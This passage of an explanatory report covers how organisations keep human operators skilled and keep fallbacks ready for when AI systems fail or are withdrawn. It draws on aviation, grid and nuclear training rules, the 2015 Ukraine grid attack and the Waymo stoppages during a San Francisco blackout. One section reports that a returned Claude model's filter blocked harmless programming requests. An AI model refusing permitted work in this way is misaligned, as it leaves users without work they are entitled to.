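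Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone". The operator of an automated system absorbs blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the system's reputation rather than the human. After Three Mile Island, officials and newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and that the control room's design misled its users. The supervisor in the invented control room could be blamed in a similar way, since the log would name her as the person who left the AI on.

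One reply to this draws on the four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is morally responsible only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. A company that gives her a button without the information or time to use it therefore keeps much of the responsibility.

Green's requirement would mean that the grid company measures how many errors its supervisors catch, and how many good orders they reject, before counting their approval as a safeguard. If the rates don't justify requiring approval for small adjustments, engineers could check a sample of them afterwards instead. The managers who let small adjustments run without approval would be responsible for that decision.

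## Keeping operators in practice

Suppose the invented grid company keeps 20 operators who can balance its grid by hand. They no longer use that skill on normal shifts, so the company has to schedule practice and needs to know how often they must practice to keep the skill.

### Setting a practice interval

The company first decides the worst unaided performance it can accept. It could simulate AI outages on a winter evening, score how well operators of varying ability cope, and find the score below which hospitals start to lose power. Suppose that threshold is 80 and an operator fresh from training scores 100. Because the AI could fail on any day, her score must not fall below 80 before her next practice session.

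The next step is to estimate how fast the skill fades. In the simplest model, exponential decay, she loses the same fraction of her remaining performance each month. After *t* months her score is 100 × *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* is the monthly rate of decay. Her score falls to 80 when *t* = ln(100/80) / *r*, or about 0.223 / *r*. This takes about 4.5 months at 5% a month and about 2.2 months at 10%.

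| Monthly decay | Score after 3 months | Months until 90 | Months until 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| 5% | 86 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 74 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

To estimate *r*, the company can test operators three months after their last session, before they have had a chance to refresh. An average score of 86 implies a rate of about 5%. With only 20 operators, the average could easily be wrong by five points in either direction. The rate could then be anywhere from 3% to 7%, and the interval from about seven months to three. Also, if the typical operator reaches 80 after 4.5 months, roughly half of the operators will already be below 80 by then.

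A session every three months is therefore a reasonable start. If each session takes a day, practice will take 80 operator-days a year. The company should keep testing operators at the end of each interval. If even the weakest score well above 80, it can lengthen the interval. An operator who scores below 80 should practise before she counts as part of the reserve again, and if several score that low, everyone needs to practise more often.

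### Why real skills may not follow the curve

Skills fade at different speeds. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, cites a NASA study which found that cognitive flying skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, erode quickly without practice. The grid company should score routine balancing separately from diagnosing a faulty measurement, and base the interval on whichever skill fades first.

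Operators can also lose some skills suddenly. The restart procedure for a grid has many steps, and an operator who forgets one of them may no longer be able to restart the grid. A written checklist might prevent this more cheaply than extra practice would.

People usually forget more slowly after they have relearned something several times, so a rate measured after someone's first course may overestimate how fast a veteran forgets. Each test is also practice, so skills seem to decay more slowly in people who take many tests. An operator can also get worse without forgetting anything if the grid has changed, for example because the company has connected two wind farms since she last ran it.

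### What airlines, grids and nuclear plants require

US airline captains traditionally go into a simulator about every six months for a proficiency check or a training course, with at least one check a year. Airline pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules don't specify how much of their ordinary flying pilots must do by hand. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload is low, and warned that pilots on flights with extra crew may get little practice.

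The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) went further, asking airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically. The agency had already added manoeuvres to the required training, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a stall. The captain decides when to fly by hand, based on factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advised against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That is sensible, but it suggests that the agency had no well-supported figure to offer.

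Both notices are advisory. In a later form, *SAFO Survey for Training*, the FAA asked airlines what they had done in response to the second one. Recommendations on manual flying from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, are not mandatory either. There is little evidence for any particular amount of practice. In an airline-industry survey described in RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a regional safety advisory, 5,650 respondents broadly agreed that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice. This is informed opinion, and the rise in handling errors shows that there is a problem but not how much hand-flying would solve it.

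The electricity industry has mandatory rules, but they require less frequent testing. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) certifies system operators by examination, and they have traditionally renewed their certificates with hours of continuing education. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires grid companies to list the real-time tasks that reliability depends on, train their operators for them, and review the list and the training every year. They must verify "at least once" that each operator can do each assigned task, and again within six months if the task changes. Companies responsible for certain critical limits on the grid must also provide emergency training on a simulator, but the standard sets no interval for it.

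An earlier version of the standard required at least 32 hours of emergency training every 12 months. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), a decision by the US energy regulator, let NERC drop this minimum. NERC had argued that a fixed number of hours ignored differences between companies. NERC was right that hours are a crude measure, but it didn't replace them with a repeated test. An operator who passed in 2017 could still count as capable today if her tasks hadn't changed. A company that gave a task to an AI might also take it off the list, and would then not have to train people for it under this standard.

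NERC's rules are more specific about restarting a grid after a blackout. *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* requires yearly training for system operators. It requires only two hours of training every two years for field staff with unusual switching tasks and for the people who start "blackstart" power stations, which can start without outside electricity. *System Restoration Coordination* requires each regional coordinator to hold two restoration drills a year and to invite each company in its plans at least once every two years.

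Power stations face stricter tests than the crews do. Each blackstart unit must be tested at least every three years, and its owner records how long it took to start and which requirements it missed. For the drills, the coordinator has to show only that it held them and invited the right companies. A crew could take twice as long as last year to restore the simulated grid, and both drills would still meet the requirement.

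NERC has also judged the need for training by how rarely accidents happen. FERC had told it to consider mandatory training for the staff who support control-room software. A NERC committee found only two events, up to May 2013, that involved both a loss of such software and a lack of training, so NERC did not require the training. FERC accepted this but told NERC to reconsider if later events suggested the training was needed. The staff who support a grid's AI could go without mandatory training for the same reason, and their skills could fade long before an accident revealed it.

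Nuclear power is the strictest of the three. Under the long-standing rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licensed operators requalify continuously in cycles of up to two years, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination every cycle. To keep an active licence, an operator must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning to her duties.

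| | Regular practice | Repeated test of each person | Evidence that it preserves skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Simulator about every six months for captains; hand-flying encouraged | Proficiency check, yearly for captains | Check results; little on how much hand-flying is enough |
| North American grids | Yearly restoration training; two regional drills a year | Once per task, and again if the task changes | Mostly proof that training took place |
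| US nuclear plants | Continuous training and a minimum number of shifts | Operating test every year; written exam every cycle | Test results, but no comparison group |

Tests of nuclear plant operators at least show whether an operator can still do the job on the day of the test, but not whether yearly testing prevents accidents. Although the United States has had no repeat of the 1979 Three Mile Island meltdown, training can't be given all the credit, because the industry also changed its equipment and procedures after the accident.

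The invented company could copy the yearly test and the supervised return to work. The minimum number of shifts would help little, because an operator could meet it by watching the AI. The company would instead have to count the hours in which she ran the grid herself.

### Training beginners

A refresher every three months can't help beginners keep a skill they haven't yet learned. Singh and colleagues list several ways to keep beginners involved: settings without AI, a minimum number of cases before they get access, access in stages, and a rule that they commit to a judgement before consulting the AI. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it. These are examples of what organisations do, without evidence of which works best. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial doesn't show how many cases to require, because all its doctors had done at least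 100 before they got AI.

At the grid company, a new operator might start by handling 60 simulated overloads without AI, ten of them with a faulty measurement. She moves on when she scores at least 80 on situations she hasn't seen, however many cases that takes. In the second stage, she records her own plan and her reasons before she sees the AI's plan, and an instructor goes through the differences with her. In the third, she uses the AI normally but takes the same unaided tests as everyone else.

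Tsim and colleagues object to moving a cohort of trainees through fixed stages, because a learner may be ready for AI on one task and not on another. They sort tasks into four kinds: those the AI can do for her, those where she works with it as an expert, those where it supports her own reasoning, and those she should learn from a human expert. The idea suits a control room, where a junior operator might use AI for demand forecasts in her first month and wait a year before using it for line switching.

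Their scheme is untested, and it relies on learners to judge their own ability. They cite a study of 80 student teams treating simulated patients, in which instructors rated diagnostic accuracy between 23% and 74%, while the students' confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. An instructor should probably decide which tasks a beginner can share with the AI, and the company may also have to enforce this with access controls. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey of medical trainees in which 85.5% already used AI tools, though 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

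Beginners also need difficult work. As the AI takes over routine cases, managers will tend to give the remaining hard ones to whoever can finish them fastest, so the company has to deliberately assign some to juniors. For example, a junior could plan for an evening with two lines out of service while a senior operator checks her reasoning and remains responsible for the orders. This takes longer, so the schedule has to allow for it, and a company under pressure to cut costs may resist that.

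### Simulators and live work without AI

In a simulator, an operator can cause a regional blackout and try again the same day. For rare emergencies, there is usually no acceptable alternative to simulator practice. But a simulator includes only the faults its designers thought of, and people may behave differently when they know that nobody will lose power. Live work exposes operators to the real grid's quirks and to colleagues on the telephone, but mostly in ordinary conditions.

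Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, or letting them choose whether to see the AI's answer. On a busy shift most operators would probably choose to see it, so the company should schedule some unassisted periods and keep to them.

Live practice puts the public at risk. Suppose each of the 20 operators balances the grid by hand for four hours a month, which adds up to 960 hours a year. Suppose also the chance of a serious mistake is 1 in 100,000 per hour with a person in control and 1 in a million with the AI. The practice would then cause one extra serious mistake about every 116 years. If such a mistake costs 20 million, the average cost is about 170,000 a year.

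In the earlier example of a reserve team, letting the team get out of practice cost an average of 6 million a year. Live practice could avoid that loss, but the benefit would disappear if a mistake during practice could black out the region and cost 700 million, because practising would then also cost an average of about 6 million a year. A good simulator might provide most of the same benefit with none of this risk.

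The company should therefore practise live only when it can limit the damage. The FAA recommends letting pilots practise with different parts of the automation switched off, for example with the autopilot off but the automatic throttle still on. The grid company could likewise hide the AI's advice but keep the separate controller that rejects unsafe orders running. A second operator could watch, with authority to hand control back to the AI. Operators would practise live at easier times, such as a mild Sunday in May, and use the simulator for harder ones, such as January nights.

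In hospitals, the risk of practicing without AI falls on individual patients. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, a doctor who practices without it is more likely to miss one during a patient's colonoscopy. A hospital could instead run the AI throughout the procedure but hide its marks until just before the doctor leaves each section of the bowel. The doctor would get practice and the patient would still get the AI's help, but the procedure would take longer.

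### How practice programmes fail

Announced tests can make a failing programme look excellent. Suppose operators lose 10% of their skill a month and the company tests them every six months. If tested without warning after six months, they would score about 55. But they know the date, so they spend the previous week revising and score 95. The company concludes that they lose less than 1% a month and need a session only every two years, so revising well leaves them with less practice.

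A cheap remedy is to test people at the start of a training day on a situation they haven't prepared for. Some airlines do this under the programme described in the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), which lets them replace fixed training hours with training and evaluation based on proficiency. The programme includes "first look" checks, in which pilots fly selected manoeuvres before any briefing or practice, so that the airline can see which skills have faded since the last session.

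A scripted drill tests whether operators can follow a plan. If everyone knows that the northern line will fail at 10:15, nobody has to work out what has gone wrong. A script is useful the first time a crew practises a procedure. After that, the instructor should change the fault, make an instrument give a false reading, or take the most experienced operator out of the room.

It is easy to mistake attendance for competence, because a training department can always produce a list of names and dates. PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, complained to FERC that NERC's standard put too much emphasis on individual records and other paperwork. It wanted an outside body to accredit training programmes instead. Accreditation might improve the courses, but an operator can complete an accredited course and still be unable to balance the grid, so the company would still have to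 test her.

The company also has to be able to act on a bad result. If only two operators on the night shift can balance the grid and one of them fails, her manager will be tempted to pass her anyway. The company therefore needs enough qualified people to take her off the reserve while she retrains. She should keep her pay during that time, because otherwise she and her colleagues will have good reason to hide what they have forgotten.

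## Running a service when its AI is unavailable

The invented grid company could have 20 well-practiced operators and still be unable to run the grid when its AI fails. Most might be asleep at home, or the control room might no longer have a screen that shows line loads without the AI. The company also needs a fallback, which means the people, procedures and equipment that keep a service running when its AI is unavailable or distrusted.

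An override is a human decision that stops or reverses a particular action of an AI system. The supervisor in the control room could stop everything the AI was doing with one switch, but then nobody would be balancing the grid. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, also says that a person may be able to stop the machine even though the organisation can't do its essential work afterwards. An inspector can test an override in a minute by pressing the switch, but testing a fallback, which keeps the service running without the AI, takes hours and requires people who know the work.

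### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They attacked ordinary control software, not AI, but the companies' response is a good example of a fallback that worked. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), at about 3:30 p.m. operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens start moving and open circuit breakers at substations. The attackers struck a second company at roughly the same time and the third about half an hour later.

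The attackers had also prepared to slow the repairs. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers. They wiped hard drives, scheduled backup power supplies to shut down, and jammed one company's call centre for three hours.

The operators took the control system offline, which stopped the attackers but did not restore power. Engineers restored it by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which took between three and six hours according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Sources disagree about how many substations went down. Idaho National Laboratory counts more than 50. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, gives "at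 least 27" and suggests that the true number is higher. The true number must be higher than 27, because the same analysis lists 30 at one company.

More than two months later, the companies were still operating the substations by hand. A fallback may therefore have to last far longer than the blackout that made it necessary. Suppose balancing the invented company's grid by hand takes five people at a time. A week has 168 hours, so this takes 840 hours of work, or 21 people working 40 hours each, without allowing for illness or holidays. The company's 20 practised operators could easily cover one night, but they couldn't cover two months without a lot of overtime.

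SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. Automation had also exposed the Ukrainian companies, since the attackers could open the breakers only because the companies had made them remotely controllable. But the Ukrainian engineers still knew their network after losing the remote controls, and closing breakers is easier than balancing a grid. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how a crew that had only ever watched an AI would cope.

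### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's utilities regulator, and the city replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline combines the two accounts.

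| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the blackout and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for remote help rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
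| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo about the ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service except where the power is still out |

The cars handled most of the dark traffic lights. Waymo says in a blog post quoted by Stanford CIS that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops, but SFMTA calculates that as many as 64 ended only when a person came to move the car. Waymo says that ordinary traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops.

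Waymo stopped new rides by suspending the service at 5:55 p.m., but it had no adequate way to remove several hundred cars from the streets at once. The hotline for reporting stranded cars failed at the same time. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline.

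Firefighters and police became the fallback for moving Waymo's cars, although they had not agreed to this role. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city had records of at least four and thought it had missed others. At the hearing, Waymo accepted that it relied too much on firefighters and police.

Waymo's filing calls the circumstances "a novel challenge", which is true of the blackout's scale. But SFMTA describes a similar difficulty earlier, in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes one evening on five calls to the same hotline and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

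### When every machine asks for help at once

An invented example shows why a company can't solve this problem just by hiring more remote workers. Suppose that it runs 1,000 automated units, which could be taxis or pumping stations. Each unit asks a person for help 0.5 times an hour, and each request takes 3 minutes. That makes 500 requests and 1,500 minutes of work an hour, which occupies 25 people. (The company would need a few more in practice, because requests don't arrive evenly.)

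A blackout then raises the rate to 10 requests per unit per hour. That makes 10,000 requests an hour, or 30,000 minutes of work, which would keep 500 people busy.

If only 25 people are on duty, they can still answer only 500 requests an hour, so each unit gets help about once every two hours. At the higher rate, a unit works for only 3 minutes between one answer and its next request. Most units would stall within ten minutes, and eventually only about 25 of the 1,000 would be working at any moment. Bringing in another 100 people would raise that number only to about 125.

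The company does much better by reducing the number of requests.

| Situation | People needed |
|---|---|
| Normal day | 25 |
| Blackout | 500 |
| Blackout, but each request takes 1 minute | 167 |
| Blackout, with 900 units safely parked | 50 |
| Blackout, with one decision for the whole area that cuts requests to 1 per unit per hour | 50 |
| Blackout, with both of the last two measures | 5 |

The company has to park its taxis early, because a taxi stopped in a junction waiting for a response can't drive itself to a depot. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

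The invented company's staffing, at one person for every 40 cars, is close to Waymo's. Waymo said that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of them work in the Philippines. A ratio like this can be reasonable on an ordinary day, when cars need help one at a time.

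### Choosing a fallback

Before choosing a fallback, the company should decide the minimum service it must provide without the AI and for how long. The invented grid company might decide that it must supply hospitals, water pumps and home heating for two months. To do so, it could burn more fuel, postpone maintenance and ask large factories to use less electricity. A taxi company might decide that it can stop all rides, since passengers can usually find another way home, but that every car must still be able to get out of traffic without help.

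The company then has to find a fallback that can deliver this minimum and that will survive whatever disabled the AI.

| Fallback | Common-cause failures it can survive | Common-cause failures that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | A bad software update, a supplier's withdrawal, an internet failure, many cyberattacks | A pandemic, a telephone failure, or equipment that people can't work by hand |
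| Simpler automation, such as a fixed schedule | A fault in the AI model, a supplier's withdrawal, an internet failure | Faulty sensors that it shares with the AI, an attack on the control network, conditions its rules don't cover |
| A second supplier's AI | One supplier's bankruptcy, bad update or legal trouble | An internet failure, a cloud provider that both suppliers use, a government order that covers both |
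| A model on the company's own computers | An internet failure, a remote supplier's withdrawal, a distant data-centre failure | A local power failure, a flaw it shares with the main AI, an order that forbids its use |

Even simple machines can be attacked. In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran got into the basic industrial controllers of a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced it to run its system by hand, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

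A second supplier is the easiest of these fallbacks to overestimate. Suppose two AI services are each down for 20 hours a year. If their failures are independent, they will be down together for less than three minutes a year. But if a tenth of that downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, they will be down together for about two hours, more than 40 times as long. Making either service more reliable in other ways would barely change this. Pendleton and colleagues examined this risk in an earlier paper (January 2024) on how much of daily life depends on a handful of very large cloud companies.

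A service that uses two data centres can still lose its AI if one event hits both. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project recommends keeping duplicate systems in different data centres, sometimes hundreds of miles apart. A utility could ask both of its AI suppliers where their computers are, and should ask again every year because suppliers move them.

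A locally held model gives the company more independence, but the company has to keep the computers, the model and the staff who understand them ready for an emergency that may never come. An old copy may also lack information about recent changes to the grid, such as a new wind farm. The local model will often be less capable than the main AI, but that doesn't matter if it can provide the minimum service.

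Most companies will need more than one fallback, because the quickest one to start is rarely the best to run for months. At the grid company, a fixed schedule could keep the power stations roughly steady while the operators get ready. The controllers Bainbridge described needed up to half an hour to learn the state of their plant, so the schedule should be able to hold the grid for at least that long. The operators can then balance the grid manually, and a second AI could relieve them after a few days if the company has reason to trust it.

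### Handing over and handing back

The supervisor will have to start the fallback when she is tired and unsure what is wrong, so the instructions should fit on a page. For the grid company, they might be:

1. Declare the fallback. The shift supervisor can do this without asking anyone.
2. Disconnect the AI and cancel any orders it has scheduled but not yet sent.
3. Start the fixed schedule.
4. Read the state of the grid from sensors that don't report through the AI.
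5. Call in the reserve operators, by radio if the telephones are down.
6. Tell the power stations and neighbouring grids who is now giving the orders.

The second step would be easy to forget. If the AI has already scheduled a power station to shut down at seven, disconnecting the AI at half past six may not stop the shutdown. The fourth step matters most when the supervisor distrusts the AI, because the AI's last report may also be wrong.

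The company then needs to rehearse the whole handover, because testing each operator's skill, as in the previous section, won't reveal that the radio has no batteries. SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access and isolate suspicious computers. San Francisco wants companies with driverless cars to test their emergency plans with the city, on the road if necessary. The Mail & Guardian piece suggests a harder exercise, in which the AI keeps running but the organisers tell the operators that they can no longer rely on it. Somebody then has to decide to stop using a system that appears to work, which the supervisor didn't do.

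In each rehearsal, the company should measure how long the crew takes to reach the minimum service and how long they can sustain it. Some should begin at an awkward time, such as a shift change, or be run without telephones, which the attackers in Ukraine tried to take away. The AI can stay on standby in case the exercise goes wrong.

Going back to the AI can be dangerous too. Suppose a hospital loses its computers and uses paper for three days, writing 2,000 entries a day about drugs, tests and allergies. When the computers return, it has 6,000 entries to type in. If the clerks can type 500 a day on top of their normal work, this takes 12 days. Meanwhile, an AI that advises on prescriptions could recommend a drug that a patient reacted badly to on the second day, because the reaction is recorded only on paper. The hospital should enter allergies and current drugs first, and keep the AI's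 advice off for each patient until that patient's record is complete.

The grid company should restore a repaired AI's authority in stages, as it would for a new one. For the first few days, the AI should only make recommendations while the operators continue to balance the grid. The reserve crew should stay on call until the AI has run the grid by itself for a while. If the company sends the crew home on the first good evening and the AI fails again that night, it will have to call back people who have just worked for three days.

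### When a supplier or a government withdraws the AI

An AI can also become unavailable when it is working properly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful widely available model, in June 2026 and cut off access for all customers worldwide about three days later. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reported that the US government had ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using the model because of the risk of cyberattacks. The same order covered Mythos 5, a more restricted version. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*).

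Customers went without a new model for about 19 days, but they had used it for only three and could presumably return to an older one, so they lost less than the headlines suggested. Some also lost money. Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June, but several American users told VTC News that they had received nothing. European customers did better because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service. The affected customers were mostly subscribers and programmers. A control room that had relied on the model for years and had let its operators go would have been much worse off after the same order.

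The model had also changed when it came back. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, Anthropic had added a filter that sometimes blocked harmless programming requests, and it limited how much subscribers could use the model. A benchmarking group, BridgeMind, said that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, apparently because the filter passed many tasks to an older model. Nobody has independently verified that figure. According to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), Anthropic then planned to charge subscribers separately for Fable 5 from 8 July, but postponed this until 12 July after complaints. A utility would have had to test the returned model as if it were new, and perhaps pay more for it.

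A supplier's political disputes can also put its customers at risk. VTC News reports that Anthropic was already suing the US government, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to provide AI for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. A hospital that used Anthropic's AI to summarise patient records would have been unable to settle that dispute, in which it had no part.

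A second supplier would have been a good fallback during the Fable 5 suspension, because the order covered only one company's models. It would help a European utility less if both suppliers were American and the US government restricted foreign access to all advanced models. The utility would then need a model from another country, a copy on its own computers or people who can do the work. A contract can require a supplier to give notice before withdrawing a service, but it can't require a government to delay a restriction, so a company needs a fallback ready from the day it starts to depend on the AI.

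### After the AI has gone

If the grid company removes its AI for good, it will be left with a control room built for watching and staff chosen and trained to watch. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title phrase for what remains in an organisation after it withdraws an AI system, including lost expertise, work routines designed around the AI, and records that contain its past judgements. Frimpong argues that organisations often assume their old abilities will return by themselves, but may find that they lack skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge, and that the remaining staff no longer trust their own judgement.

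Frimpong's argument is conceptual, and his two cases give little direct evidence of lost skill. He acknowledges that nobody has published an independent account of how Amazon's recruiters worked after the company dropped a biased hiring tool. His other case, a Dutch algorithm that helped officials wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of benefit fraud, has a thorough public record, but the record doesn't show whether the officials had become worse at judging claims. It does show that harm can continue long after officials stop using a system, since in 2021 the government had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims.

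Some abilities may well come back quickly, especially if people have only stopped paying close attention, as the endoscopists may have done. But removing the AI can't bring back an engineer who retired eight years ago, or give her replacement the practice on winter nights that he never had. The invented company estimates that rebuilding the skill of balancing the grid would take two years.

The company should therefore rebuild its team before it removes the AI, if it has the choice. It could hire and train at least 25 operators, let them run the grid for longer and longer periods with the AI on standby, and disconnect the AI only after they have run the grid through a winter. It would also have to check its own records for the AI's influence. If the AI had spent years adjusting the estimates of how much power each line can safely carry, the operators would still be relying on its judgement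 whenever they looked one up.

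## Why firms keep too little human skill, and why the loss can be hard to reverse

So far, the invented grid company has done whatever would keep the power on. A real company would weigh the cost of practice, rehearsals and a reserve team against its own gains from them, which may be much smaller than society's. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this choice. The models assume that AI erodes people's skills, so they can't be evidence that it does. They do show why a company that fully understands the danger might still let the skills go, and why getting them back could be hard.

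### How much work preserves a skill

Singh and colleagues model a firm whose AI does a task better than its worker whenever the AI is working. The AI's capability is the quality of its output when it works, and its reliability is how often it works. The firm chooses the worker's engagement, *h*, which is the share of AI-assisted work in which she stays actively involved.

In each period, she forgets something because of the work the AI does without her:

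*γ* × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *π*) × gap

She also learns something from the work she takes part in:

*φ* × *h* × *π* × (1 − *π*) × gap

Here *γ* is the rate at which skill erodes, *φ* is the rate at which she learns, *π* is the chance that the AI fails, and the gap is how far her skill falls short of the AI's capability. The learning term contains both 1 − *π* and *π* because the researchers assume she needs a working AI to learn from and occasional failures to practise on.

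Her skill stays level when the two amounts are equal. The gap and 1 − *π* appear in both and cancel, which leaves *φhπ* = *γ*(1 − *h*). The engagement that just preserves her skill is therefore

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Suppose *γ* is 0.3 and *φ* is 0.5, as in one of the paper's illustrations. If the AI fails 45% of the time, she has to take part in 57% of the work to keep her skill. That share rises to 86% if the AI fails 10% of the time, and to 98% if it fails 1% of the time. With a 1% failure rate, the firm pays for both the AI and nearly all the human work it had hoped to save.

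The required share rises because she gets her practice from the AI's failures. When the AI fails 10% of the time, she loses six times as much skill in a period without any involvement as she would gain in a period of full involvement. When it fails 1% of the time, she loses sixty times as much.

This result depends on how people learn. Singh and colleagues also consider other kinds of learning, and the table applies their general formula to two of them, using the same *γ* and *φ*. The "simulated failures" column adds a fixed amount of learning equal to the most that real failures could provide.

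| Chance that the AI fails | Learning needs real failures | Simulated failures also teach | Learning comes only from working with a functioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 57% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 86% | 61% | 37.5% |
| 1% | 98% | 70% | 37.5% |

Bainbridge observed that people come to understand a plant by acting on it, which suggests that control room workers can't learn everything they need alongside a functioning AI. If so, a more reliable AI gives them fewer chances to learn. Simulators help because they let a company give workers practice with failures that its AI no longer produces.

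Nobody has measured *γ* or *φ* for a control room, and the answer depends heavily on them. Another example in the same paper sets *γ* at 0.011 and *φ* at 3.4. With those values, a worker whose AI fails 1% of the time needs to take part in only 24% of the work. The model also assumes that anyone at least as good as the AI never loses skill, which may be wrong for experts if the Polish colonoscopy result is real.

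### Why the firm pays for less

Involving a worker who is worse than the AI lowers output today, so a firm with no rivals does it only if it may need her later. It needs her only when the AI fails, so the revenue it gets from an extra unit of her skill is proportional to *π*. It also has to pay a more skilled worker a higher wage. As the AI becomes more reliable, she needs more involvement to keep her skill, but the firm has less reason to involve her.

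In the illustration with *γ* at 0.3, the AI has a capability of 0.5 and currently fails 45% of the time. The paper's formulas imply that if the firm expects a 35% failure rate in the next period, it will involve workers whose skill is below about 0.29, and that if it expects a 25% failure rate, it will involve no workers.

The firm also trains its weakest workers only towards the lowest skill that makes them a worthwhile fallback, and lets the skills of better workers decline towards that level. This might leave the grid company with a crew that can handle an outage on a mild Sunday but not one in the cold of January.

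In this model, a failure costs the firm only the revenue from work it doesn't complete. When a grid fails, most of the harm may fall on other people. The reserve team in the earlier example costs 6 million a year and prevents an average of 12 million in losses. If the company bears less than half of those losses, it saves money by disbanding the team. For example, if it bears a fifth, the team prevents only 2.4 million a year of the company's own losses.

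According to Singh and colleagues, a 2025 working paper by Bastani and Cachon finds that motivating people to stay alert becomes prohibitively expensive as AI becomes more reliable, so a firm may prefer a less reliable AI. An example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a supervisor needs an extra 50 per shift to make careful checking worth her effort, and the company can tell she checked only when she catches an error. If the AI makes an error every ten shifts, a bonus of 500 per catch is enough. If it makes one every 1,000 shifts, the bonus has to be 50,000, and she may wait years for it. The average cost per shift is the same, but few people would work hard for a reward that far off. By planting errors, the company could reward her sooner without making the AI less reliable.

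### When trained workers can leave

When a company trains an operator, her next employer may get the benefit. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms won't pay for skills that workers can use anywhere, because the return goes to the workers. In Singh and colleagues' model, this holds when workers care little about how much skill a job builds. Each firm then usually involves its workers less than a firm whose workers couldn't leave would, and never more.

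If workers care a lot about building skill, the result can reverse. Firms in the model all pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete by offering work that builds skill. They concentrate on workers who are almost as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future wages most. In this case, firms involve workers more when the AI is more capable, but may involve them more or less when it is more reliable.

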